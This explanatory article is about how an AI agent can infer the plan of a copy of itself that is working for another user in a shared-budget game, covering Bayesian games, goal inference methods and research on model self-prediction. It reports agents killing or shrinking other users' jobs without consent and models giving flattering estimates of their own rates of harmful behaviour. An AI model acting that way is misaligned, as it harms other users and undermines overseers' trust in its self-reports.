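# Inferring a co-player's intentions when instances of one AI model play with different plans

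## Copies of one model with different plans

Inferring a co-player's intentions means working out, from what another agent does in a game, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. Researchers in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for players who know little about how their opponents think. But a single language model can run as many copies at once, each working for a different person under different instructions. When two of these copies meet in the same game, each has good grounds for predicting how the other reasons, though it may have no idea what the other's user wants.

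Suppose two researchers each leave an AI agent running overnight with a queue of computing jobs. The agents, A and B, are instances of one model, meaning that they have the same weights (the numbers set by training) but separate conversations. They share a budget that is too small for both queues. In each round, an agent either keeps to its share or takes more, and at the end of the round each can see what the other took. Neither can read the other's instructions. If B takes more than its share in the first round, A cannot tell whether B is doing so once to meet a deadline or will keep doing so until morning, and the two cases call for different responses.

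Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a larger version of this situation, in which 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent and the agents shared one overnight budget. Each agent worked in its own context and had a job-control tool that let it submit its own jobs and kill or shrink other people's. A single Claude Opus 5 agent handling all the requests reached 64% of the best achievable value. A team of Opus 5 agents reached 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. GPT and Qwen agents killed or downsized a peer's job without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. These rates give an agent a first guess about a copy of itself, but they are averages over many users and nights, so they may not predict what a copy working for a particular user will do on a given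 night.

Developers expect copies of one model to meet while acting for different people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, mentions Claude negotiating for one person with an agent that acts for another, "potentially but not necessarily another instance of Claude". Under this guidance, whether or not the agent is a copy, Claude should be courteous to it as long as it is courteous too, need not follow its instructions, and may treat it with suspicion if it turns adversarial.

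### What the copies share

Both instances follow the same policy, π(action | history, z). It gives the probability of each action given the history of play, which both instances can see, and the private context z, which only the acting instance can see. The private context holds the instance's instructions, memory, observations and earlier reasoning. In the running example, π(take more | nobody has overdrawn yet, z) might be 0.9 when z contains a deadline at six in the morning, and 0.1 when z contains a note that the results can wait until next week. In a sense A knows π, since it runs π itself and can ask what it would do in B's position. But it does not know B's z, so it does not know which of the two probabilities applies.

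People often call two such agents "the same AI", which can mean several things. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out the philosopher David Chalmers's candidates for what counts as an individual AI. The model is the abstract function defined by the architecture and weights. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running that function for a time, while a virtual instance is the model running on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. A thread is a series of successive virtual instances that continue the same conversation. By these definitions, A and B are two virtual instances of one model.

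Most of what two instances can share is of limited help in predicting a plan. Instances with the same weights have the same π, but their z can differ. Two models that developers fine-tuned (trained further) from one original have less in common. They probably have similar habits, and perhaps similar faults, but their policies are no longer identical. Two instances may also read and write a common memory, such as a notes file, which gives them shared facts. They could even share a plan if the file contained one and both sets of instructions allowed it, but A would still be working through A's queue. Instances may also be trained on related rewards, the scores that training pushes a model to raise. Developers can train several instances on a joint score, which favours joint strategies, or train two copies as opponents in a debate, where they argue for opposite answers despite having the same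 weights. Instances that had the same role in training, such as writing or critiquing code, will behave in similar ways, but two code writers will still write different programs for different clients.

If B's z is identical to A's and both have seen the same history, π gives both the same probability for every action. Their actions can still differ, because a language model draws its output at random from those probabilities. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes tests in which groups of agents chose between two simulated servers, one of which had failed and recovered but was still listed as down in the status report. In one test, twelve agents with the same record of rejections had to decide whether to try the recovered server. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 58% of them did, and every group sent requests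 to both servers. In another test, nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a record of one successful request and all chose the recovered server, in all 24 runs, although it could serve only six of them and the other server had room for two. Identical contexts also soon diverge. An instance's own reasoning becomes part of its z, so a random difference in the copies' reasoning makes their contexts differ too.

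*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal study of how to tell AI agents apart, traces an agent's goals to the training data, alignment training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment. A and B share the first three but may differ in the other three. In the view of Arbel and colleagues, goals do not attach reliably to a model, an instance or a thread, and a cluster of copies may share a goal or have conflicting ones.

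Copies of one model can't be assumed to recognise each other and cooperate. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open-weight models whether another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of responses said yes. Hao and Ho then fine-tuned the models on plain statements about what "I" refers to. Versions trained to identify with their preferences said yes 83% of the time, those trained to identify with their weights said yes 70% of the time, and those trained to identify with the running process never did. The answer evidently depends on what training has taught a model to mean by "I", so it doesn't reveal the other deployment's instructions. A and B, which have different plans, are also less alike than the deployments in the experiment.

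### One action, four explanations

In round three, B takes more than its share. B's goal may explain this, if its user asked for as many finished jobs as possible and mentioned nobody else. Or B may want to be fair to both researchers but mistakenly believe, for instance, that A's queue is already empty and the spare budget would go to waste. B's plan could also explain it. A plan includes how an agent will respond to what others do, so if B plans to match whatever A took in the previous round, B takes more than its share in round three because A did so in round two.

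Intention, the outcome a plan aims at, is harder to separate from the plan. Two instances may both have written down "take extra for the first three rounds", one to finish a simulation that it cannot interrupt and the other to leave A short. They act the same way as long as things go as expected. If the simulation crashed in round two, only the second instance would still have a reason to take extra.

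A would want to respond differently in each case. If B has a mistaken belief, one message might correct it. If B is matching A's moves, A can fix the problem by taking less itself. Neither response would help if B's goal leaves out A's user.

### Drawing the players by lot

When player A is uncertain about player B's goal, A's best action depends on what B wants. B's action depends on what B thinks A wants, so A needs a belief about B's belief, then a belief about B's belief about A's belief, and so on without end. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) avoids this regress by adding a first move to the game, in which chance draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player sees only its own type, which covers what it wants and what it believes, including its information about the others. A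 single distribution over types then replaces the endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

Harsanyi also described the same device as a lottery that picks the players from hypothetical populations, each containing a mixture of types. For instances of a language model, these populations are close to real. A provider runs many copies at any moment, each with some z, and some fraction of the copies that end up sharing a budget are working for users in a hurry. Harsanyi's model fits this case worst in its assumption that every player knows the distribution, because an instance has no access to those fractions.

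The draws need not be independent, and for copies in one workplace they probably are not. Suppose that both researchers are in a hurry with probability 0.3, neither is with probability 0.5, and each is the only one in a hurry with probability 0.1. Before reading its own instructions, A should give a probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to B's user being in a hurry. Once A reads that its own user has a deadline, the figure becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A's private context has told it something about B's before B has done anything. (Whether A's own decision is evidence about B's decision is a separate question, and a more disputed one.)

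Theorists now call games of this form Bayesian games. A strategy in such a game specifies an action for every type the player might have had, not just its actual type. Magazinnik explains in *Static Games of Incomplete Information*, an MIT course lecture, that this is because the other players do not know which type they face, and their actions depend on what each possible type would do. The policy π is a strategy in this sense, with z as the type. Two copies of one model therefore have the same strategy but may have different types. A language model's context can also contain an explicit plan, so it is convenient to count the plan as part of the type, along with the goal and the beliefs.

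The terms for this inference come from Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability an observer gives to each type before seeing any action. The likelihood is the probability that a given type would take the observed action. The posterior is the probability of each type given that action, and it equals the type's prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all types. In one of Magazinnik's examples, three quarters of incumbent politicians are good. Good incumbents produce low inflation with probability 2/3, and bad ones with probability 1/5. A voter who sees low inflation should then believe that the incumbent is good with probability (2/3 × 3/4) / (2/3 × 3/4 + 1/5 × 1/4) = 10/11.

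A player's beliefs about the other players' types affect which strategy is best for it. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes about the others. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a Bayesian game, each type's strategy must be a best response for that type.

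### The shared budget as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose that each round is worth the following to the two users, with A's user first in each pair.

| | B keeps to its share | B takes more |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its share** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A takes more** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs make the round a Prisoner's Dilemma. If A cares only about its own user and the game lasts one round, A does not need to infer anything about B, because taking more is better whatever B does. A's user gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps to its share, and 1 instead of 0 if B takes more. The same holds for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to take more, and each user gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both kept to their shares.

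This changes when z contains a different goal. An instance instructed to count both users equally adds up the two numbers in each cell. It does better by keeping to its share whatever the co-player does. The total is 6 rather than 5 if the co-player also keeps to its share, and 5 rather than 2 if the co-player takes more. A single action can therefore be some evidence about an instance's goal.

When the game is repeated, A's best choice depends on the co-player's plan. Over ten rounds against a co-player that always takes more, A's user gets 10 if A also takes more every round and nothing if A always keeps to its share. If the co-player instead keeps to its share until A takes more once, and then takes more in every later round, A's user gets 30 if A keeps to its share for all ten rounds, but only 5 + 9 = 14 if A takes more from the start. A therefore needs to identify the co-player's plan,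 preferably before making a mistake that reduces its user's total.

A cannot recover all of B's z from B's actions alone. Ten rounds of a two-way choice have only 1,024 possible outcomes, while a private context may be thousands of words long. A needs only the parts that affect what B will do next, but B's actions may not reveal those parts.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that some instructions show in an agent's behaviour more clearly than others. 69 agents bought and sold the belongings of Anthropic employees, each under a private system prompt based on an interview with its user. In two of the four parallel markets, every agent ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. One user asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy, which was immediately obvious from the agent's messages. Other users asked their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but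 almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices their users had named in the interviews. After allowing for those prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on what sellers received, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. The market was small, however, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

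## Predicting what each plan would do

A can start by listing the plans B might be following and working out how probable each of B's possible actions would be under each plan. These probabilities are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

Albrecht and Stone's 2018 survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, calls this type-based reasoning. Each type on the list specifies a complete policy. An observer whose list includes the right plan, or one close enough, may identify it from a few actions, whereas learning a co-player's behaviour from scratch may take many observations.

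### Where the candidate plans come from

Someone who knows the game can write the list of plans by hand. For the shared budget, the list might have four plans. For each plan, the table gives the probability that B takes more than its share in the next round, depending on what A has done so far.

| B's plan | A has never taken more | A took more last round | A took more earlier, but not last round |
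|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep to its share | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Always take more | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Match what A did last round | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Keep to its share until A takes more once, then always take more | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In every cell of the table, B has a 5% chance of doing the opposite of what its plan prescribes. If the probabilities were zeros and ones instead, one slip by B would permanently rule out its actual plan.

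A handwritten list of plans contains only those its author thought of. This one, for example, leaves out taking extra for the first three rounds and then stopping.

A program can instead generate the list from the rules of the game. Suppose a plan fixes B's first action and B's response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. That makes five two-way choices, so there are 2⁵ = 32 plans. If B can remember two rounds, there are 21 choices and more than two million plans. Another option is to keep a single rule and vary a number in it, such as the probability that B takes more after A has done so. The observer then has beliefs about that number, as in a poker program that Albrecht and Stone describe.

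Candidate plans can also come from records of past play. A research group that had logged a few hundred nights could sort the agents by how they behaved and treat each category as a candidate. This gives realistic plans, though only for users and tasks like those in the logs. Albrecht and Stone report that agents in a pursuit game could play well even when the co-player's true type was missing from their list, if the list included a similar one.

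The observer also has to assign each plan a probability before play starts. In the experiments in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), these prior probabilities significantly affected an agent's long-term payoffs, and the size of the effect depended on how far ahead the agent planned.

When the players are copies of one model, A can also list private contexts instead of plans ("the deadline is at six", "the results can wait", "be fair to the other researcher") and use the shared policy π to get the probabilities. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) defines a task of this kind, in which a model must find the hidden input z that makes an observed output most probable under its own policy. In one of the paper's tests, a model saw a response and had to pick which of five wordings of a question had produced it. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 61%, compared with 20%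 for guessing. The wordings were paraphrases of each other, so it may well be easier to tell whether a co-player has a deadline.

### Probabilities from the value of each action

If A knew B's goal and beliefs, it could assume that B always takes the action with the highest value. One mistake by B would then contradict the assumption. Researchers therefore often use a noisy-rational model, in which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

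P(a | plan) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(a′))

V(a) is the value of action a to an agent with this plan, and the sum runs over all available actions. β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose that in one round of the shared budget, B expects A to keep to its share. If B counts only its own user, taking more is worth 5 and keeping to its share is worth 3. With β = 1, the probability that B takes more is e⁵/(e⁵ + e³) = 148.4/168.5, or about 0.88. If B counts both users equally, taking more is worth 5 and keeping to its share is worth 6, so the probability is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁶), or about 0.27. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

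| β | P(B takes more), if it counts only its own user | P(B takes more), if it counts both users equally | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.047 | 21 |

The ratio shows how strongly a single overdraw points to the selfish goal, and it depends heavily on β. A has no obvious way to find β except from cases where it already knows the goal. The units matter as well, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β.

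Language models turn scores for possible next words into probabilities by the same formula, with temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, in place of 1/β. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models whether a sentence came from a high or a low temperature. The models did no better than chance, even on sentences they had just written. After a request for a crazy sentence, they nearly always answered "high", whatever the setting.

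B's beliefs affect the calculation through V. If B counts both users equally but expects A to take more, then taking more is worth only 2 to B, while keeping to its share is worth 5, and the probability that B takes more falls from 0.27 to 0.05. In a repeated game, V also has to include the later rounds. A selfish B that expects A to retaliate until morning will value restraint highly, so A must work out what B expects A to do before it can compute V. This is the main practical objection to the approach. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that the computation grows exponentially with the complexity of a multi-agent setting, and that people usually have to supply the candidate goals.

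The formula also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. That is plausible for an agent that weighs its options and sometimes misjudges them. It fits less well when a language model misreads the output of a tool, because the chance of misreading doesn't depend on how serious the consequences would be.

### Running one's own policy with a guessed goal

An agent that already knows how to play can skip calculating values and instead infer which goal would have led it to act as the other player did. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a method called Self Other-Modeling (SOM). Each agent uses the same neural network to choose its own actions and to predict the other player's. The network takes the state of the game, the acting player's goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and gives a probability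 for each action. For an agent A with a co-player B, the method works as follows:

1. A starts with equal weight on every goal that B could have.
2. On its own turn, A gives the network the state of the game, its own goal and its best current guess at B's goal. It draws its action from the resulting probabilities.
3. When B acts, A runs the same network from B's position. The guess at B's goal now goes in the slot for the acting player's goal, and A's goal goes in the other slot.
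4. A compares the network's prediction with what B did. It adjusts the guess at B's goal, leaving the network's weights alone, to make B's action more probable. It does this several times, usually ten, for each action it sees.
5. After the game, reinforcement learning updates the weights according to the reward.

Raileanu and colleagues tried SOM on three games. In the coin game, two agents move around a grid with coins of three colours, and each agent has a colour that the other cannot see. Collecting a coin in either agent's colour raises their shared reward, while collecting one in the third colour lowers it. SOM agents earned more than three kinds of comparison agent. One kind had no model of its partner, and the other two learned to predict the partner's next action without inferring a goal. Those two predicted about half of the partner's actions correctly but collected as many harmful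 coins as coins in the partner's colour. SOM agents collected significantly more coins in the partner's colour than harmful ones.

In the recipe game, two agents compete for overlapping ingredients and only one can finish its recipe. SOM won about 75–80% of its games against the comparison agents, which won 15–20%, but it lost by a large margin to an agent that knew its opponent's recipe from the start. SOM had a smaller lead in the door game, where one agent must stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. An agent has to learn both roles itself before it can use its own policy to predict a partner in either one.

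Across the three games, SOM agents inferred the right goal and kept that inference until the end in about 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, four fifths of these correct inferences came within the first five steps.

These agents each trained their own network, though on the same game and in the same way. Two instances of a language model are more alike, because they share weights. But the SOM agents only had to choose among three colours, four recipes or five doors, whereas a language model's private context can hold any instructions a user might write.

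### Plans as short programs

Much behaviour follows routines that an observer can predict without knowing what they are for. Jha and colleagues give the example of a person stepping into a crosswalk, whose next few moves are clear even to someone who doesn't know their destination. Their method, ROTE, represents a plan as a short Python program. A language model reads a record of what an agent saw and did, and writes many programs that might have produced the agent's actions. The prompt asks for concise code, on the principle that the shortest program that fits the record will predict new cases best.

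Each program outputs one action for each situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the program's action gets 0.9 and the other five get 0.02 each. ROTE then weights each program by how well it fits the record, can replace poor programs with new ones, and combines the best into a prediction of the next action. The handwritten table for the shared budget works the same way with ε = 0.05. Its third row is the program "if A took more last round, take more; otherwise, keep to the share". Unlike the noisy-rational model, this scheme gives disastrous and harmless mistakes the same probability.

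Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE in a grid world, on agents that followed ten handwritten scripts and on people acting out the same scripts. It predicted actions more accurately than the rival methods, by up to 50%, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of human predictors. After watching an agent for 20 steps in one environment, ROTE could also reuse its programs to predict the agent's actions in a new one better than its rivals, without further observations. It was slower than some rivals at predicting a single step but needed much less computation over many steps, because rerunning a program takes almost none. People were better than ROTE at anticipating some goal-directed routines, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

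The test closest to A and B's situation used a household simulator in which language models did the chores. The task was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next, and ROTE was again the most accurate. Its predictions were significantly worse when its programs had to follow a rigid structure of states and transitions than when they were free-form code.

A language model can also predict what a program will do by reading it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. The models were significantly less accurate on strategies that used random choices.

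However, B's real plan is probably not a program. If its instructions are "finish the simulation tonight, but be considerate", what they require in round four depends on how the model interprets "considerate". A program can summarise what B has done so far, but only π determines what B will do under such an instruction.

### Whether a model can predict itself

A can find out most directly by running π on the candidate context. If A can start fresh instances, it can give 20 of them B's supposed instructions and the history of play, then count how many take more. If 14 do, the estimated probability is about 0.7, give or take 0.1. But this requires 20 runs for every candidate in every round, and many agents can't start instances. If A can't, it has to predict from within its own conversation what a copy of itself would do, and researchers disagree about how well models can do this.

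Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether it would favour the wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same facts about the first model. On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to facts about itself that an outside observer lacks. They suggested that it may simulate its answer internally and then identify the property.

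Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offered a simpler explanation: a model may predict itself best only because similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself. To test this, they measured the probabilities that 21 open models gave to sentences and words, then asked each model which sentence was more grammatical or which word was the better continuation. The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers agreed with the other's probabilities. But a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities no better than with those of a nearly identical model, such as a version that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models as Binder and colleagues had, and they acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave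 differently.

Later results are mixed. Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models did, without special training (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict it more than explanations by models from other families did, even stronger ones. Neither study compared a model with a near-twin, so similarity might explain both results. Two studies of smaller models found no advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other as well as they predicted themselves. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that the explaining model's general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

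Much of this dispute does not matter for A, which only has to predict a copy of itself. No model is more similar to A than its copy, so similarity would serve A as well as introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this does not show they are aware of their own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise note that a model could get Binder and colleagues' result by simulating its own computation, which would be enough for A even though they do not count it as introspection in the strict sense.

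The accuracy of the predictions matters more to A, and the evidence on it is discouraging. Even after training, the models in Binder and colleagues' main experiment were wrong about half the time. They had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it, and the training did not clearly improve their ability to coordinate with copies of themselves. They also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story. An agent that reasons for a page before each move also produces a long output, so its moves may be hard to predict for the same reason. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They asked GPT 5.2 to predict, without reasoning, how it would decide ethical dilemmas after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas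 were.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions of how often a model behaves in a certain way under different conditions, which is the kind of prediction A would have to make. They used nine behavioural evaluations and twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when a user pushes back, with each exam subject as a separate condition. They compared the predicted and measured rates using a correlation that would be 1 if the predictions tracked the differences between conditions perfectly and 0 if they did not track them at all.

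| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing its own record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
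| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. Its answers fitted its own behaviour barely better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates of their own rate were also flattering, averaging 0.15 below their estimates for AI agents in general. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than small ones, although a small improvement could have gone undetected. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved its descriptions of the behaviour in the training data, but it also changed that behaviour, so the descriptions partly fitted the model as it was before fine-tuning.

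This correlation measures roughly what A needs to tell plans apart, which is knowing in which contexts π takes more or less. The contrast between a user with a deadline and a user without one is more obvious than most of the differences in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, so A may do better than these figures suggest. Still, if A has records of how instances have behaved under various instructions, it should trust those over its own sense of what it would do.

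### The wrong policy or the wrong context

A can mispredict B by misjudging the shared policy π, or by judging π correctly but applying it to the wrong private context, most likely its own.

Suppose, as before, that a copy with a deadline takes more with probability 0.9 and a copy without one does so with probability 0.1. If A overestimates its own restraint, it might put the second probability at 0.02. When B takes more, A will then treat this as 45 times as likely with a deadline as without one, rather than 9 times, and will be too quick to conclude that B has a deadline. The flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar measured could produce this error.

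Now suppose A knows both probabilities, and A has a deadline but B does not. If A imagines being in B's position but mistakenly imagines still having a deadline, it will predict that B takes more with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. A may then take more itself to avoid losing out, even though B was going to keep to its share.

People often make this second mistake. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) recounts experiments in which listeners considered objects the speaker could not see when interpreting the speaker's instructions. It also describes the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of reasoning from the viewpoint of someone who does not know what you know. Language models have a further reason to be prone to this mistake, because A's own instructions remain in its context while it predicts B, even if A decides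 to disregard them. SOM builds in a version of the mistake in step 3, where A enters its own true goal although B would have only a guess.

There is little direct evidence on language models. Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash play both a leader that could see a whole room and a follower that could see only two metres ahead. The leader located the target object in 35% of 100 tasks, but the pair reached it in only 17%. In one failure, the leader saw an apple across the room and told the follower to move forward, and the follower walked into a wall. Baek and colleagues attribute the gap to the leader's failure to take the follower's perspective. However, a single agent with full sight reached the target in only 16% of tasks, so poor navigation could explain most of the gap. A newer model, GPT-5, was able to take another's perspective, at least on a simple test.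 Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave it a story in which a character holds a false belief about where an object is. GPT-5 put almost all the probability on the character acting on that belief, whether or not it knew where the object really was. But the story stated what the character believed, whereas A is not told B's instructions.

Showing A all of B's context would reveal whether A had been using the wrong context or misjudging B's policy, because its predictions would stay poor only in the second case. Blandfort and Pawar's models still did badly when they could see the exact test items, so misjudging the policy is a problem in its own right. Knowing the policy perfectly would not be enough either. In another of their tests, each model acted in invented scenarios based on a description of the evaluation. Because the model itself was acting, the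 policy was correct by construction. Its behaviour in the invented scenarios correlated with its behaviour in the real ones at 0.14 on average, although the figure reached 0.56 on one evaluation. Similarly, A could run an exact copy of B and still predict B badly if A's guess at B's instructions missed an important detail.

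## Updating beliefs about the plan from observed actions

A now has a list of plans and, for each one, the probability of every action B could take. To turn these into a belief about B's plan, A needs a prior and a rule for revising it after each round. Two plans are enough to show the calculation. A sharer takes more than its share in 10% of rounds, perhaps because its jobs sometimes run over, and an opportunist does so in 30%. In all other rounds, both keep to their share. Neither plan depends on what A does.

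### The prior, and one's own plan as a sample

If A knows what fraction of instances are sharers, it can use that fraction as its prior. Suppose 60% of instances on jobs like this one are sharers, according to the provider's published figures, and A and B are drawn independently at random. Then A should assign a probability of 0.6 to B being a sharer, whether A itself is a sharer or an opportunist. Because A already knows the fraction of sharers, its own plan gives it no further evidence about B.

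A will rarely have such figures. Suppose instead that A doesn't know the fraction of sharers, q, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before A looks at its own plan, the chance that B is a sharer is the average of q, which is 1/2. The chance that A and B are both sharers is the average of q², which is 1/3. If A then finds that it is a sharer, that is evidence that sharers are common, and the chance that B is one too rises to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

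Laplace's rule of succession extends this to larger samples. If s of the n instances that A knows about are sharers, the next one is a sharer with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). As n grows, A's own plan soon has little effect on this probability. If A has records of 100 other instances and 60 of them were sharers, the probability is 61/102, or 0.598. If A also counts itself as a sharer, the probability rises to 62/103, or 0.602.

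People also use themselves as samples. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* cites evidence that people expect others to choose the strategy they prefer themselves, along with a Bayesian argument that they ought to. The argument is that anyone who ignored a sample of one would have to ignore a sample of any size. But this works only if A's plan is typical. If A's user added a rule about fairness after a quarrel with a colleague, A has reason to think its plan is unusual and should give it less weight as evidence about the other player's.

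The inference reverses if someone assigned the copies different roles. If a developer pairs a sharer, which economises, with an opportunist, which finishes its jobs as fast as possible, then a copy A that finds it is a sharer can conclude that B is an opportunist. If A is unsure whether it is in such a pair, gives this a probability of d, and otherwise reasons from the uniform prior, the probability that B is a sharer is (1 − d) × 2/3. At d = 1/4 this is back to 1/2, so A's own role is no evidence about B's. When d is higher, A's being a sharer is evidence that B is not.

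In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) use a formula that covers all these cases. It divides the probability that A's and B's types occur together by the total probability of A's type, as in the earlier case of the two researchers with related deadlines. But an agent that meets strangers doesn't know how likely types are to occur together, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy have it start from an assumed prior and rely on what it observes.

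### Updating the odds

The update is easiest with odds. A multiplies the prior odds between two plans by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed action under one plan divided by its probability under the other. When B takes more than its share, the ratio is 0.3/0.1, so the odds that B is an opportunist triple. When B keeps to its share, the ratio is 0.9/0.7, so the odds that B is a sharer are multiplied by about 1.29. It takes between four and five fair rounds to offset one overdraw.

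Suppose A is a sharer and starts with the 2/3 probability above that B is a sharer too, which is odds of 2 to 1. B keeps to its share in the first two rounds, and the odds rise to 2.6 and then 3.3. In round three B takes more than its share, and the odds drop to 1.1. A's probability that B is a sharer has gone from 0.67 to 0.77 and then to 0.52. One overdraw has more than undone the effect of two fair rounds, but it has not convinced A that B is an opportunist.

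The order of the rounds doesn't matter, because each action multiplies the odds by a fixed number. After ten rounds, A needs only the number of times B took more.

| Overdraws in ten rounds | Odds that B is a sharer | Probability that B is a sharer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 6.4 to 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.43 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.11 to 1 | 0.10 |

Mistakes are still common after ten rounds. About 7% of sharers take more in at least three of them, and A would think each of these players was probably an opportunist. About 15% of opportunists take more in at most one round, and A would be at least 86% confident that each was a sharer.

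### How many rounds it takes

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to work out how fast the evidence builds up. A fair round adds ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.251 to the log odds that B is a sharer, and an overdraw subtracts ln 3 = 1.099. If B really is a sharer, the average gain per round is

0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.116.

If B is an opportunist, the log odds move the other way, by an average of

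0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 = 0.154.

These averages are Kullback–Leibler divergences, Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)), where P(a) is the probability of action a under the true plan, Q(a) is its probability under the rival plan, and the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence depends on which plan is true. A learns faster from an opportunist because overdraws are the more informative action and an opportunist overdraws more often.

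The natural log of 20 is 3.00, so if A starts from even odds, it needs about 3.00/0.116 = 26 rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1 when the co-player is a sharer, and about 3.00/0.154 = 20 rounds when it is an opportunist. If A starts at 2 to 1 in favour of a sharer, it needs about 20 rounds for a sharer and 24 for an opportunist.

The figures are averages, and individual cases vary a lot. If B is a sharer and takes more twice in 26 rounds, A goes from even odds to 46 to 1 that B is a sharer, but if B takes more four times, A reaches only 3 to 1. A will have reached 20 to 1 by round 26 for about half of all sharers. If a night has ten rounds, A will usually have to decide how to treat B long before it is sure.

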